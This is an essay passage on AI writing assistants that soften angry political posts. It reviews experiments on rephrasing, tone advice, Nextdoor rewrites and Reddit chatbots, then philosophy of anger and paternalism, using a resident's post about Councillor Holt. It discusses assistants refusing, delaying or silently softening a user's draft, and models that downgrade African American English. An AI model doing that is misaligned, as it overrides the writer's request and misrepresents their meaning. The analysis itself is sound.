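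Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens in *Reactive Writers*. They watched replays of writing sessions with 19 people who had just used an opinionated assistant, and analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. Suggestions tended to arrive before people had worked out what they wanted to say. They began to ask whether they agreed with the point on the screen instead of searching their memories for one. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted a series of critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong!" Participants still felt in control because they could always delete the text.

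By the time the resident pastes in the Holt draft, they have already formed their opinion and written it down. If Bhat and colleagues are right about the mechanism, a finished rewrite should influence the writer less than suggestions that appear mid-sentence. A phone keyboard that offers "has disappointed many of us" after the resident types "Councillor Holt" is much closer to these experiments than a chat window is.

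The assistants in these experiments were also deliberately biased, much more strongly than an ordinary polishing tool. The researchers didn't test whether people who accept a calmer version of their own message become less angry, or less sure that they were right to be angry. The resident might read "Councillor Holt's decision disappointed me" and decide that it is a fairer description, or might post it while still just as furious, and the neighbours would see only disappointment.

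## Do suggested rewrites improve political exchanges?

Softening a draft is easier to defend if the writer can see the milder wording and accept, edit or ignore it, as with a suggested rewrite. In an experiment on conversations about gun control, suggested rewrites made the other person feel better understood and did not change either person's policy views. Many writers take an assistant's advice on tone, but there is little evidence that one conversation with an AI changes how they write afterwards.

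### Strangers arguing about guns

In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) paired 1,574 Americans for live text chats in October 2022, each with someone who disagreed with them about gun laws. People who wanted stricter laws talked to people who thought the laws were about right or should be looser. The researchers randomly chose which pairs would have AI help, and only one person in each of those pairs got it.

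The software intervened when that person tried to send their first message longer than four words. GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, suggested three rephrasings, and the writer could send one of them, edit any version or send the original. The software repeated this every other turn, up to a planned total of four interventions.

Each of the three versions used a different technique. One restated the other person's main point to show that the writer had understood it. Another validated the other person's view without agreeing, with a phrase like "I can see you care a lot about this issue". The third was simply more polite.

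Two of these techniques add something for the reader rather than delete insults. Suppose a neighbour answers the Holt post by saying that the council couldn't afford the library, and the resident types "That's what Holt wants you to think." A restating version might be "You're saying there was no money for the library, but I think that's what Holt wants you to believe." This keeps the resident's suspicion of Holt and shows the neighbour that the resident read the comment.

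Argyle and colleagues report that participants accepted two-thirds of the suggestions, or 1,798 of 2,742. Elsewhere they count 899 original messages replaced by a rephrasing, exactly half as many, and don't explain the difference. The acceptance rate is therefore uncertain, but many participants clearly used the suggestions. About 40% of the accepted versions were the polite kind, and the rest were split evenly between the other two kinds.

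People whose partner received at least one suggestion rated the conversation 4 percentage points higher than the control group did, on questions such as whether they felt heard and understood. They also scored 2.5 points higher on "democratic reciprocity", the willingness to respect political opponents and let them argue their case. In chats that reached all four suggestions, the gain in democratic reciprocity was about 6 points. The people using the assistant didn't rate their own conversations any higher, but their democratic reciprocity rose by nearly as much as their partners' did.

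Views on gun regulation changed no more in the chats with the AI assistant than in those without it. Argyle and colleagues found this reassuring, since the assistant had improved the conversation without pushing anyone towards a position. They also checked that the rephrased messages stayed on the same topics as the originals. That check can't rule out the changes of position other researchers have found in AI edits, because messages for and against background checks are on the same topic.

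There are a few reasons for caution. Only 44% of participants were in chats that ran the planned length, so the figure for four suggestions depends on the assumption that the AI didn't affect who stayed. The researchers found no lasting effect when they contacted participants again nearly three months later. And the software offered suggestions whatever the tone of the message, so the experiment tested help with disagreement more than help with anger.

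It is also unclear what the partners gained, since they felt understood partly because of sentences that GPT-3 wrote and the other person only selected. But the writers' own respect for opponents rose, which suggests that they often meant what they selected.

Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen (2025), in *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, extended this work to how people reply. They used a language model to vary political messages about issues in the US and UK, then measured the quality of the replies. A better tone, reasons for the position and a willingness to compromise all improved the replies, while the partisanship of the message made no difference. Together, the three helpful features made a high-quality reply about 1.6 to 2 times as likely. As in the gun study, attitudes to the issues didn't change.

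So an assistant can suggest something besides a milder tone. For example, the resident could keep "disgrace" and add a sentence on why the library closure was avoidable.

### Who takes advice about tone?

The assistant in the gun study offered finished sentences, but an assistant can also recommend only a tone and leave the rewriting to the writer. *AI-based writing assistants for emotional tone* (Hagedorn, Klinger and Sassenberg, 2026), published in the journal *Cyberpsychology*, reports three studies that tested this approach.

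In the first two, 1,532 people in the UK imagined haggling with a bicycle repair shop by email. Each wrote one sentence telling the shop how they felt about its offers so far. An AI classified the sentence as positive, negative or neutral. It advised people who had been positive to sound "assertive" if they wanted a better offer, and people who had been negative to sound "friendly" if they wanted to make a good impression. People who had been neutral got one or the other. A comparison group got one of the two suggestions at random.

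In the first study, 57% of people chose to revise their message when the advice responded to what they had written, compared with 36% when the advice was random. In the second study, the figures were 58% and 40%. Highlighting the word that most needed changing made no consistent difference.

In the second study by Hagedorn and colleagues, people were more likely to revise when the assistant advised them to be tougher (53%) than when it advised them to be friendlier (45%). The difference in the first study was in the same direction but could have been chance. The researchers had expected the opposite. So people who are willing to take advice on tone don't necessarily want to sound nicer, at least when they're bargaining over a bicycle.

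In the third study, 408 other people read the messages from the shop's point of view and rated them on nine-point scales. They didn't know that an assistant had been involved.

| Advice to the writer | What recipients rated | Advice fitted to the message: original → revised | Advice given at random: original → revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound friendly | How positive the message was | 3.8 → 4.7 | 3.7 → 4.7 |
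| Sound friendly | Whether they would enjoy working with the customer | 3.8 → 4.6 | 3.8 → 4.7 |
| Sound assertive | How negative the message was | 3.7 → 4.2 | 3.7 → 4.5 |
| Sound assertive | Willingness to make concessions | 5.2 → 4.7 | 5.2 → 4.2 |

The friendly advice had the promised effect, but the assertive advice backfired by making recipients less willing to make concessions. Although earlier research on negotiation had found that anger can win concessions, Hagedorn and colleagues suggest that their recipients may have found the tougher messages inappropriate or had little reason to care about an imaginary repair.

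The bicycle assistant justified its advice by predicting that a stranger would make a better offer, and the prediction was wrong. An assistant makes the same kind of prediction if it tells the resident that a calmer letter will make Holt more likely to reopen the library, and it usually knows even less about the recipient than the bicycle assistant did.

### Nextdoor's kinder versions

Nextdoor has tried suggested rewrites in real quarrels between neighbours. Its feature, announced in *Neighbors can use generative AI for a kinder and more engaging community* (2023), used OpenAI's technology to suggest a kinder version of any comment that triggered the Kindness Reminder, the site's existing prompt to reconsider.

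According to Nextdoor's *Transparency Report 2023* (2024), 26% of the people who saw an AI-written version adopted it. That is far below the two-thirds in the gun study, but those participants were paid volunteers who knew the conversation was research, and many of their messages presumably needed no changes. Nextdoor's users had written something that the software flagged as likely to break the rules, and they may well have intended what they wrote.

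In 2023, 36% of people who saw a reminder, with or without an AI rewrite, edited or withheld their comment. The share was the same in 2022, when reminders came without rewrites. Perhaps the AI version mostly saved effort for people who would have edited anyway. It may also have worked better than the old reminder, but the company didn't report the two separately, so the combined figure could hide the difference.

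Nextdoor also credits the reminders with a 15% fall in content that broke its rules, but doesn't explain how it measured this. Only 0.16% of people who saw the AI version sent feedback, for example that it had changed their meaning or didn't sound like them. In a press release, Nextdoor (2024) took this as a sign of "high satisfaction". But a person who dislikes a suggestion can ignore it, and 74% didn't adopt the one they saw.

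The feature has lasted. Nextdoor (2026) still listed AI-powered reminders among its tools this March, without saying how often people accept the rewrites.

### Rewrites that don't sound like the writer

People who answer hateful posts have more reason than most to be angry, so their replies are a useful test of whether a rewrite can still express anger. Schmidt and Koch built a browser extension for them, described in *In-Browser Human-AI Co-Writing for Counterspeech* (2026). Users had to enter some of their own ideas, and a Llama model then offered three replies to choose from and edit.

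Ten people, recruited through the researchers' own contacts, tried the extension. They answered three hateful posts unaided, then answered the same three with the extension. Other participants rated the assisted replies higher on all five qualities they were asked about, especially empathy, which rose from 3.1 to 4.0 out of 5. These scores are weak evidence that the extension improved the replies, because the raters often disagreed with one another and everyone had already answered each post once before getting help.

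The interviews, with five of the ten, are more informative. One person welcomed the restraint, saying they weren't "really nice" when replying on social media and worried that this reflected badly on the group under attack. Another objected to stock phrases such as "I understand where you're coming from", because this person didn't understand and didn't want to pretend to. Schmidt and Koch had told the model to put empathy ahead of the user's instructions, so requests for sarcasm or blunt judgement often had no effect. They now recommend offering several kinds of non-toxic reply, including factual correction, disapproval and restrained humour.

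The same problem could easily arise with political drafts. "I can see you care a lot about this issue" is a decent thing to tell a neighbour who disagrees about guns, but the resident may not want to say it to Holt.

A larger trial found the same tension in a milder form. Li, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration*, asked 550 people to reply to posts that were sceptical of vaccines. Some wrote alone, some wrote with an AI from the start, and some had an AI rewrite their draft. On a seven-point scale, the rewriting group rated their replies as more effective than the group who wrote alone did (6.2 against 5.7), but less true to their own tone (5.7 against 6.3). The two groups were about equally sure that their replies expressed their real thoughts, and the rewriting group was no more willing to post them. The writers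 were rating their own replies, so the results don't show whether a sceptical reader would have found the rewritten ones any better.

Suggestions also take time to read. In Schmidt and Koch's study, the average reply took 3.9 minutes with the extension and 2.5 without it, even though people were answering posts they had already answered. An optional rewrite can therefore add friction, which may help if the writer spends the extra time comparing versions.

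Developers shouldn't treat the acceptance rate for suggested rewrites as proof that writers prefer the calmer message, because it seems to partly measure convenience. In *Comparing Sentence-Level Suggestions to Message-Level Suggestions in AI-Mediated Communication* (Fu, Newman and colleagues, 2023), participants played legislators' staff answering letters from constituents. Those who could call up a complete draft from GPT-3 finished three replies in 8.5 minutes, about half the time of those without help. About three-quarters of the wording they sent was the AI's, and they left 26% of the replies unedited. They were starting from a blank page on someone else's behalf, which makes accepting a draft more tempting than it would be for someone who had already written their own message.

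### Five chatbots and 893 Reddit users

A more ambitious idea is to change the writer instead of the text. *Taming Toxic Talk* reports a field experiment with this approach in seven Reddit communities between August 2023 and April 2024. The communities ranged from a forum for cute animal pictures to two about India. The researchers had approached the moderators of 58 communities.

The researchers invited people to chat with a bot, without payment, if their comments had been removed and had also scored as toxic on Perspective, the classifier that OpenWeb used. About 12% of those invited agreed, or 893 people. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of the chatbots or to a control group that was not contacted again.

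All three chatbots in the first wave opened by asking why the person had written the removed comment. One had no particular style, one told stories to show why the comment was a problem, and one appealed to the community's rules. Many people got defensive or found the bots condescending. For the second wave, the researchers made the bots more casual and had them open with a broader question. One bot asked what makes an online conversation productive, and the other asked about something the person had done online and wasn't proud of.

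| | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed to take part | 396 of 1,995 (20%) | 497 of 5,398 (9%) |
| Conversations with some self-reflection | 12% | 34% |
| Conversations with some hostility | 29% | 11% |

The second approach produced better conversations, but fewer people accepted the invitation. Some of the improvement may come from differences in who accepted, because the invitation also no longer mentioned the removed comment.

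The two waves produced 553 conversations, typically with three messages from each side. About 21% included some self-reflection, though this wasn't always remorse. One person enjoyed venting "from the safety of a keyboard" and saw no reason to stop. Others described being lonely, or having grown up in homes where anyone who didn't push back lost. Another person first defended an insult as a response to "disgusting" remarks but, one message later, agreed that they had "said something I shouldn't have".

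The researchers compared each person's comments in the four weeks before and after moderators removed one of their comments, and found that the chatbots had no effect on behaviour. People who had been assigned a chatbot wrote comments that were no less toxic than the control group's, and moderators were no less likely to remove another of their comments. This was true for each chatbot individually and for all of them combined.

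An experiment with 893 people could easily miss a small effect, such as the 6.4% drop in offensive replies that Twitter's prompt produced in a trial with more than 200,000 users. The bots also ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old, and a current model would probably be less condescending. But the people who reflected on their behaviour had already had good conversations with the old bots, and they didn't improve more than anyone else.

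The researchers favor the explanation that the reflective people seldom posted toxic comments in the first place, so they had little room to improve. People with a more toxic record were more likely to be hostile to the bot. Some participants may also have just been polite, or may have meant to change but didn't.

### Why a draft is easier to change than a habit

Accepting a suggested rewrite is easier than changing a habit, because the writer only has to press a button to replace the text on the screen. To change a habit, the writer has to remember a conversation with a chatbot two weeks later, in a different argument, after someone else has been rude. Many of the Reddit participants also already knew that their comments were toxic, so pointing it out told them little they didn't know.

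The Reddit bots also intervened later, after moderators had removed a comment, when the person already had something to defend. A suggested rewrite appears before anyone else has seen the message, and the writer can accept it without admitting to anything.

So an assistant can be useful without reforming anybody. It can offer help again with the next draft, though writers may tire of its suggestions as Twitter users tired of the prompt. Developers also shouldn't justify interruptions by claiming that they will teach people to be civil. The resident asked for help with four sentences, so discussing how the resident generally behaves online would be out of place.

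### Who is the rewrite for?

In the gun study, the person without the assistant benefited more than the person who had it. That is fine for a researcher who wants better political conversations, but it is a less obvious selling point for an assistant meant to help the writer.

The two interests sometimes coincide. If the resident is answering a neighbour who voted for Holt, both probably gain when the neighbour feels heard. A letter asking Holt for a meeting is similar to the friendlier messages to the bicycle shop, in which the writer was supposed to want to make a good impression.

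The public post is harder to assess. Holt would benefit from a version that drops "disgrace", but the resident asking for help is trying to remove her from office. The other neighbours are onlookers, and these studies provide very little evidence about them. Nextdoor's count of rule-breaking posts measures what the company wants from a discussion, and Schmidt and Koch's raters, who come closest to ordinary bystanders, couldn't agree on which replies were better. The next section takes up the separate question of whether a calmer post would win over more voters.

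An assistant could at least say who a rewrite is meant to reach, as in "Here is a version for neighbours who still support Holt." This gives the resident a reason to consider the rewrite and makes it easy to reject if they are writing for different neighbours.

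## What is lost when political anger is softened?

Softening an angry message can change what the writer claims as well as how polite it sounds, because anger usually implies that somebody has done wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether that makes anger worth expressing when it achieves nothing. Research suggests that insults mostly harm the person who makes them, while anger tied to a vote may help increase turnout.

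### Anger that fits the facts

In 1965 the writer James Baldwin and the conservative editor William F. Buckley debated race in America at the Cambridge Union. Buckley agreed that black Americans suffered terrible discrimination, but he warned that their anger would only make things worse for them. In *The Aptness of Anger*, the philosopher Amia Srinivasan (2018) calls this argument the "counterproductivity critique". She grants, for the sake of argument, that anger generally makes things worse, but argues that this doesn't determine whether the anger is justified.

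She compares Buckley to an unfaithful lover who tells an angry partner that anger will only lead to more cheating. The lover may be right, but is avoiding the question of whether the cheating was wrong.

For Srinivasan, anger is apt only if someone has committed a moral violation. The angry person must also know about it, be angry for that reason, and be angry in proportion to it. She compares apt anger to the appreciation of beauty. A person who knew about every injustice and felt nothing would be missing something, even if they always acted correctly. People also communicate through anger, publicly marking a wrong and calling on others to see it as one.

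Her account helps to explain why "furious" and "disappointed" differ in meaning as well as strength. If I am disappointed that you betrayed me, I imply that I wish you hadn't, whereas if I am angry, I imply that you shouldn't have. An assistant that changes the resident's post to "Councillor Holt's decision on our library disappointed me" therefore removes an accusation of wrongdoing as well as the accusation about money.

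Srinivasan argues that feeling and expression don't separate easily, so the resident may not be able to feel furious and simply write more calmly, as a critic might suggest. Someone who grew up raising their voice when angry can't just decide to be angry quietly, and for a speaker like Baldwin, finding the words was part of getting angry. Her point seems weaker when the writer has handed over a draft for editing, since the resident has already been angry in their own words. But the argument about communication still applies, because neighbours who read only about disappointment don't learn that the resident wants them to be angry too.

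None of this shows that the resident's anger is apt. Srinivasan writes mainly about victims of systematic injustice, and a library closure may be just a budget decision the resident dislikes. If Holt sold her vote, the anger is easier to justify, but only if the resident knows she did. Srinivasan considers anger based on a reasonable mistake excusable but not apt.

In *Oppositional Anger*, Fakhoury (2021) argues that anger can be justified by a fact other than the person's reason for being angry. So the resident could be wrong about the money and still be rightly angry, if the closure was unjust for some other reason. In *Haters gonna hate*, Bertram (2019) accepts Srinivasan's argument but points out that judging whether anger is apt requires an independent theory of right and wrong. This is a good reason for an assistant not to judge a writer's anger at all, because it would first have to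 take a position on the politics.

### Payback, and a rage that aims at change

Martha Nussbaum made the best-known recent case against anger in *Anger and Forgiveness* (2016). She argued that anger normally includes a wish for payback, either by making the offender suffer or by lowering the offender's status. Thomason's review of the book quotes her as saying that the first wish involves "magical thinking", because the offender's pain doesn't cancel the victim's, and that the second is "narcissistic". According to the University of Chicago Magazine, Nussbaum counts political vitriol as a form of payback that can keep a society from making constructive gains.

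She makes an exception for a rare state called Transition-Anger, whose entire content is "How outrageous! Something must be done about this."

Srinivasan argues that anger doesn't have to include a wish for payback. Someone betrayed by a friend may want the friend to recognise the hurt they caused, even though recognising it could well be painful, without wanting the friend to break a leg. The disagreement is partly about which feelings count as "anger".

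"Vote her out in May" could express either of Nussbaum's kinds of anger, because the resident may want Holt to suffer or may want a councillor who will reopen the library. "Disgrace" looks more like an attempt to lower Holt's status. But an election is partly a contest over which candidates deserve their standing, so the objection to lowering someone's status has less force against a voter than against someone pursuing a private grudge.

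The philosopher Myisha Cherry distinguishes five types of anger and defends one of them. The other four are unproductive in struggles for justice, according to an interview published by UC Riverside (2021) about her book *The Case for Rage*. She calls the type she defends "Lordean rage" after the writer Audre Lorde, who thought anger could be a source of energy for progress. Cherry says this rage aims for change, motivates productive action and has an inclusive outlook. She thinks people should keep it "focused and strong" instead of replacing it with friendlier emotions.

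Cherry and Nussbaum agree more than their titles suggest, since both approve of outrage aimed at a remedy. They disagree about how common it is and how long people should hold on to it. Nussbaum treats the kind she accepts as a rare exception, while Cherry thinks ordinary people often feel the kind she defends and should cultivate it.

### Tone policing and the case for civility

Tone policing means responding to a complaint by criticising how the person expressed it. Critics usually object that it lets the other side avoid the complaint. In an interview with Publishers Weekly, Cherry attacked people who pretend they can't listen to calls for justice unless the people making them say please. Srinivasan argues that appeals to civility tend to protect the status quo, because oppressed people have the most reason to be angry, and excluding anger from politics excludes them.

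An assistant does something similar, on a small scale, if it comments on the word "disgrace" but offers nothing about the library. The comment silences nobody, because it is private and the resident asked for help with wording, but the resident may still feel judged.

The main reply is that civility lets opponents keep talking. Neighbours who disagree about the library still have to share a street, and shared standards of politeness let them discuss it without first settling who is right. Some evidence supports this. In the gun-control chats, people felt better understood when their partner had help with rephrasing. Feinberg and Frimer studied tweets by Donald Trump and Joe Biden and the number of followers each gained, and concluded that incivility reduces interest in what a politician has to say (reported in PsyPost, 2023).

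This is a good argument for courtesy in a conversation. It is less convincing for a post that urges people to vote, because the resident may not be trying to start a conversation with Holt. It also works only if Holt is held to the same standards when she answers.

### What an insult does to the person who makes it

In *The Montagu Principle* (2018), Frimer and Skitka tested whether politicians gain from attacking their opponents. The title comes from Mary Wortley Montagu's remark that "civility costs nothing and buys everything". They tracked approval of the US Congress and President Trump over time, then ran four experiments with 4,837 participants. Some participants read real exchanges between Trump and his adversaries, and others read a speech by an invented politician.

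Civility either improved the speaker's reputation or made no difference. Even people who described themselves as diehard Trump supporters thought better of him when he answered a personal attack politely. Uncivil remarks made the speaker seem less warm, which explained the loss of approval. They had little effect on the target's reputation or on who seemed to have won the exchange.

That last result matters most for the resident, who presumably wants to damage Holt's standing. If it applies here, calling her a disgrace will mainly affect what neighbours think of the resident. But these studies were about politicians, whose careers depend on approval. A resident who isn't running for office may not mind seeming less warm, and neighbours may forgive someone who is rude to an official more readily than they would forgive a rude official.

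Frimer and colleagues (2022) analysed 1.3 million tweets by members of Congress and found that incivility rose by 23% between 2009 and 2019. Uncivil tweets drew more likes and retweets, but the researchers warned in SPSP's *American Politicians Have Become Less Civil on Twitter Over Time* that this attention isn't necessarily approval. The political scientist Mia Costa similarly found that divisive rhetoric brings television appearances and donations, but that politicians do better in elections and in passing laws when they avoid it (interview with Grossmann, 2025, *If we don't like polarizing politicians, why do we get them?*).

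Readers also disagree about what counts as uncivil. *Incivility Does Not Exist* reports that people with populist beliefs or feelings of social marginalisation see less incivility in the same kind of behaviour, and that this perception partly determines whether they punish a candidate for it. So an assistant should find out which readers the writer has in mind before warning that "this will put readers off".

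### Does anger get people to vote?

In *Election night's alright for fighting* (2011), Valentino, Brader and colleagues asked people to write about something in the last presidential campaign that had made them angry, anxious or enthusiastic, and then asked about five activities, including attending a rally and donating money. Anger raised participation in each by nearly a third, but anxiety and enthusiasm didn't. The headline of the university's press release, *Anger motivates people to vote, study shows* (2011), is misleading because voting wasn't one of the five activities. The experiment relied on what people reported shortly after writing about their anger.

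In a later study, *Reassessing the Effects of Emotions on Turnout*, Phillips and Plutzer (2023) surveyed 4,000 Americans in 2017 and 2018 and matched about 60% of them to official voter records. After accounting for whether people had voted in 2016, they found no clear effect of anger on recorded turnout in the 2018 midterm elections (p = 0.11), and worry was a better predictor.

But what people are angry about may matter. Phillips and Plutzer asked a random half of respondents what made them angry in politics and the other half what made them angry in the news. Among people in the politics group who hadn't voted in 2016, the predicted chance of voting was 12% at a middling level of anger and 19% at the highest. In the news group, anger made almost no difference. This fits the idea that people act against whatever made them angry, but the gap between the two groups could be due to chance.

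Researchers also found that angrier nonvoters were more likely to claim they had voted. Studies that rely on self-reports therefore probably exaggerate how much anger mobilises people.

The strongest evidence comes from two experiments reported in *Field Experiments Invoking Gloating Villains to Increase Voter Participation* (Huber, Gerber and colleagues, 2025). Civic groups mailed letters to registered voters in Mississippi in 2014 and Florida in 2019. The outside of each letter asked the voter to think of a politician they couldn't stand. Inside, it continued, "Imagine how happy they'll be if people like you don't vote." The letters raised turnout by 1.7 percentage points in Mississippi, from 26.9% among people who got no letter, and by 1.3 points in Florida, from 12.6%.

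In follow-up surveys, this message made people expect to feel angrier than the other versions did, and voting was a way to avoid that feeling. But anger may not be the whole explanation. In Mississippi, another letter described how happy an admired politician would be if the reader voted. It raised turnout by an estimated 1.0 point, and the difference between the two letters' effects could be due to chance.

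The successful letter contained no insult and named nobody. It gave readers a way to act on the anger they already felt. The resident could do the same by writing "Councillor Holt will be delighted if you stay at home in May", which is pointed but polite.

### When outrage earns likes

What people write also depends on what other people reward. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise moral outrage and applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. When a user's outraged tweets got twice the usual number of likes and shares, the user expressed 2% to 3% more outrage the next day. The increase is small, and these data alone can't show that the likes and shares caused it.

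Two experiments with 120 people each directly tested whether likes affect which tweets people choose to post. In a simulated Twitter, participants repeatedly chose which of two political tweets to post, trying to get as many likes as possible. They learned to choose outraged tweets when these earned more likes. Half the people in the second experiment got more likes for neutral tweets, and they learned to choose those instead.

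Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues measured how much outrage people expressed, which may differ from how much they felt. A later paper, *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks* (Brady, Luo and colleagues, 2023), found that readers see more outrage in posts than the people who wrote them report feeling. This leads readers to overestimate how hostile and extreme whole groups are.

An outraged post may reflect what earned likes last week as much as what the writer feels, which complicates the defence of anger. This also gives a writer who is only mildly annoyed a practical reason to choose calmer words. But it doesn't help an assistant tell that writer from one who is furious, and an assistant that softens both writers' posts will misrepresent the furious one. Asking "How angry do you want this to sound?" would at least let the writer decide.

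### An opponent, a supporter and an official

Much of the disagreement about tone comes from treating all readers alike. If the resident wants to win over a neighbour who voted for Holt, a calmer version probably helps because it keeps the neighbour listening. But the evidence doesn't show that calmer wording persuades people. Rephrasing had no effect on policy views in the gun-control chats, and Frimer and Skitka measured approval of the speaker, not agreement with the speaker's position.

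Neighbours who already oppose Holt need a reason to turn out, and the field experiments suggest that anger can give them one. But they may not enjoy insults, if they resemble the diehard Trump supporters who preferred politeness. The best version for them may express anger about the closure but use restrained language about Holt.

A letter to Holt herself is the hardest case to judge. None of these studies measured whether angry letters change an official's decision. The closest evidence is the bicycle-shop experiment, where tougher messages made recipients less willing to make concessions, but a repair shop, unlike a councillor, doesn't face re-election. A councillor may easily dismiss one furious letter as rudeness, but she might conclude from two hundred that her seat is at risk. If an AI turned all two hundred into polite notes of concern, she could easily miss that risk.

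An angry message can also help people other than its author. PsyPost cites research on the "radical flank effect", in which a radical group makes more moderate groups in the same movement look better. The resident's post might make the official library campaign seem reasonable by comparison, though Feinberg and Frimer raised this possibility only as a question for future research.

### Who bears the cost of sounding reasonable?

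A rule that softens all angry messages equally mainly affects people with a grievance, because people who are content with the council rarely write furious posts about it. Victims of injustice often have to choose between expressing justified anger and improving their situation, a choice Srinivasan calls "affective injustice". The choice is harder for people already stereotyped as violent or shrill, because their anger gives listeners an excuse to ignore them. Telling them to calm down also suggests that solving the problem is their job.

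Another loss involves dialect. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) describes a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, which showed that people labelling tweets for hate-speech research had tended to mark features of African American English as toxic. Classifiers trained on those labels reproduced this pattern and were up to twice as likely to label tweets in that dialect offensive. Labellers were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them which dialect it was probably in.

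The problem hasn't gone away. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, tested a widely used toxicity classifier and found that it scored African American English as 1.8 times more toxic on average than standard American English. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) covers 19 more recent language models from nine organisations. All 19 rated texts in African American English as more likely to express anger, and 18 rated them as more toxic. The difference in anger ratings was fairly small and statistically significant for only nine models. The difference in ratings of how professional the texts sounded was about five times as large and significant for all 19.

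An assistant that adds friction whenever a draft sounds angry would probably interrupt some writers more often than others for the same complaint. Because the gap in professionalism is much larger, a "make it professional" button could treat these writers even more unequally.

Models also tend to replace dialect with standard English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports tests of six open-weight models with real tweets. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room" as the next words. Constructions such as "ain't nobody" triggered the preference most strongly. The tests measured how models continue a text rather than how they edit one, but a neighbour who asks an assistant to polish "Ain't nobody asked us about the library" could easily get back "We were not consulted", which no longer sounds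 angry or like the neighbour.

In *The reasonable person machine*, Freese (2026) described edits that "soften the tone" as "automated self-policing". She accepted that they sometimes protect people, since institutions reward writers who sound calm and detached, but she worried that "reasonable" often means the language those institutions already prefer. Someone appealing against a benefits decision may want to sound like the institution, but the resident asked only for polish.

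### The four sentences of the Holt draft

Calming the draft has a different effect on each sentence:

| Original | A calmer version | What the change removes |
|---|---|---|
| "Councillor Holt is a disgrace." | "Councillor Holt has let this town down." | Contempt, but not blame |
| "She took money from Brightwater Homes to close our library." | "Councillor Holt accepted a payment from Brightwater Homes in return for closing the library." | Nothing that matters, since the accusation remains |
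| "I'm furious and you should be too." | "I'm disappointed, and I hope you share my concern." | The claim that Holt did wrong, and the demand that readers respond to it |
| "Vote her out in May." | "Please bear this in mind in May." | The instruction to act |

The third sentence loses the most. Srinivasan thinks anger is for marking a wrong and calling on others to respond, and the sentence does both without insulting anyone. A classifier that scores emotion might still flag it first. The fourth loses its purpose too, because readers who only bear something in mind may not vote.

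Changing the first sentence does the least damage. "Has let this town down" still blames Holt, and the writer may lose less goodwill by using it if Frimer and Skitka's findings apply to residents. Some writers will still want to keep "disgrace" because they mean that Holt is unfit for office, not just that she made a bad decision.

The tone of the second sentence is fine, but the third sentence depends on the second. If the money was a campaign donation that Holt openly declared, the resident may have much less to be angry about, however well the post expresses that anger.

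## Is it paternalistic to slow down a writer who asked for help?

Paternalism means interfering with a person's choice for that person's own good without their consent. By that definition, telling the resident that the claim about Holt's money needs support isn't paternalistic, because the resident still gets the edited post and can ignore the advice. Holding the post back overnight is usually paternalistic, unless the resident asked for the delay. But friction can be wrong without being paternalistic, and some philosophers think paternalism is sometimes right.

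### Three conditions and six responses

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin proposes three conditions. An act is paternalistic if it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, if that person hasn't consented, and if the only reason for it is a belief that it will benefit them. The responses to the Holt draft do very differently on this test:

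| Response | Interferes with liberty or autonomy? | Lacks consent? | Only for the writer's good? | Paternalistic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full polish, then a one-line note | No | Yes, if unrequested | Perhaps | No |
| Question before any help | Slightly | Usually | Not if the edit depends on the answer | Mildly, if the aim is to make the writer think again |
| Suggestion to wait | No | Yes, if unrequested | Usually | No |
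| Enforced delay | Yes | Yes, unless the writer switched it on | Often | Often |
| Silent softening | Yes | Yes | Depends on the developer's motive | Yes, if it is for the writer's sake |
| Refusal | Arguable | Yes | Seldom | Seldom |

The note fails the first condition for the same reason as a health warning on a cigarette packet, which Dworkin says doesn't interfere with a smoker's liberty or autonomy. Silent softening is much more clearly paternalistic. Dworkin counts it as interference to lie or to withhold information that a person has a right to, and he points out that people can't consent to something they don't know about.

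Refusal is harder to classify. Dworkin describes a father who doubts a child's financial sense and leaves the money to a sibling to spend on that child's behalf. The child had no legal claim to the money, so it isn't obvious that the father interfered. The resident may have no claim to an AI's help either, and can still post the original draft. *Internal and External Paternalism* uses a broader definition that includes interfering with a person's decision-making, which might cover a refusal meant to make the resident reconsider. But most refusals probably aim to protect Holt or the company rather than the resident.

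The word "only" in the third condition causes a problem, as Dworkin acknowledges. Suppose a company delays angry emails partly to spare its users regret and partly to avoid bad publicity. Under a strict reading of the definition, the company's selfish motive means the delay isn't paternalistic, which seems wrong.

A response can also pass the test without being good. Participants in the Facebook trial disliked notices they were free to ignore, and a note can be condescending without restricting anyone.

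### Mill's bridge

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that society may use power over an adult against their will only to prevent harm to others, and that the person's own good "is not a sufficient warrant". But he allowed people to reason with, persuade and even plead with someone making a mistake, so he would presumably have accepted the note.

Mill made an exception for a person about to step onto an unsafe bridge. In Dworkin's version, the person speaks only Japanese, so bystanders can't explain the danger and may hold him back to find out whether he knows about it. If he does know and still wants to cross, a soft paternalist lets him go, while a hard paternalist thinks it is sometimes right to stop him.

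The philosopher Joel Feinberg developed soft paternalism. *A Restriction Maybe, but is it Paternalism?* (2007) quotes his view that the state may prevent self-harming conduct only when it is "substantially nonvoluntary", or when a temporary intervention is necessary to find out whether it is. Ignorance, coercion and derangement can all make a choice less voluntary. Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* that Feinberg was writing about criminal law. A writing assistant can't imprison anyone, so its friction needs less justification than a criminal ban, but it still matters whether the writer's choice is informed and voluntary.

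The accusation against Holt resembles the bridge case because the resident may not know that "She took money" reads as an allegation of bribery, or that the payment was a declared donation. But the bystanders are justified in grabbing the traveller because he can't understand a warning, whereas the resident can, so an assistant can explain the problem. Where the resident may be missing facts, soft paternalism therefore supports a note and perhaps a question, but not a delay.

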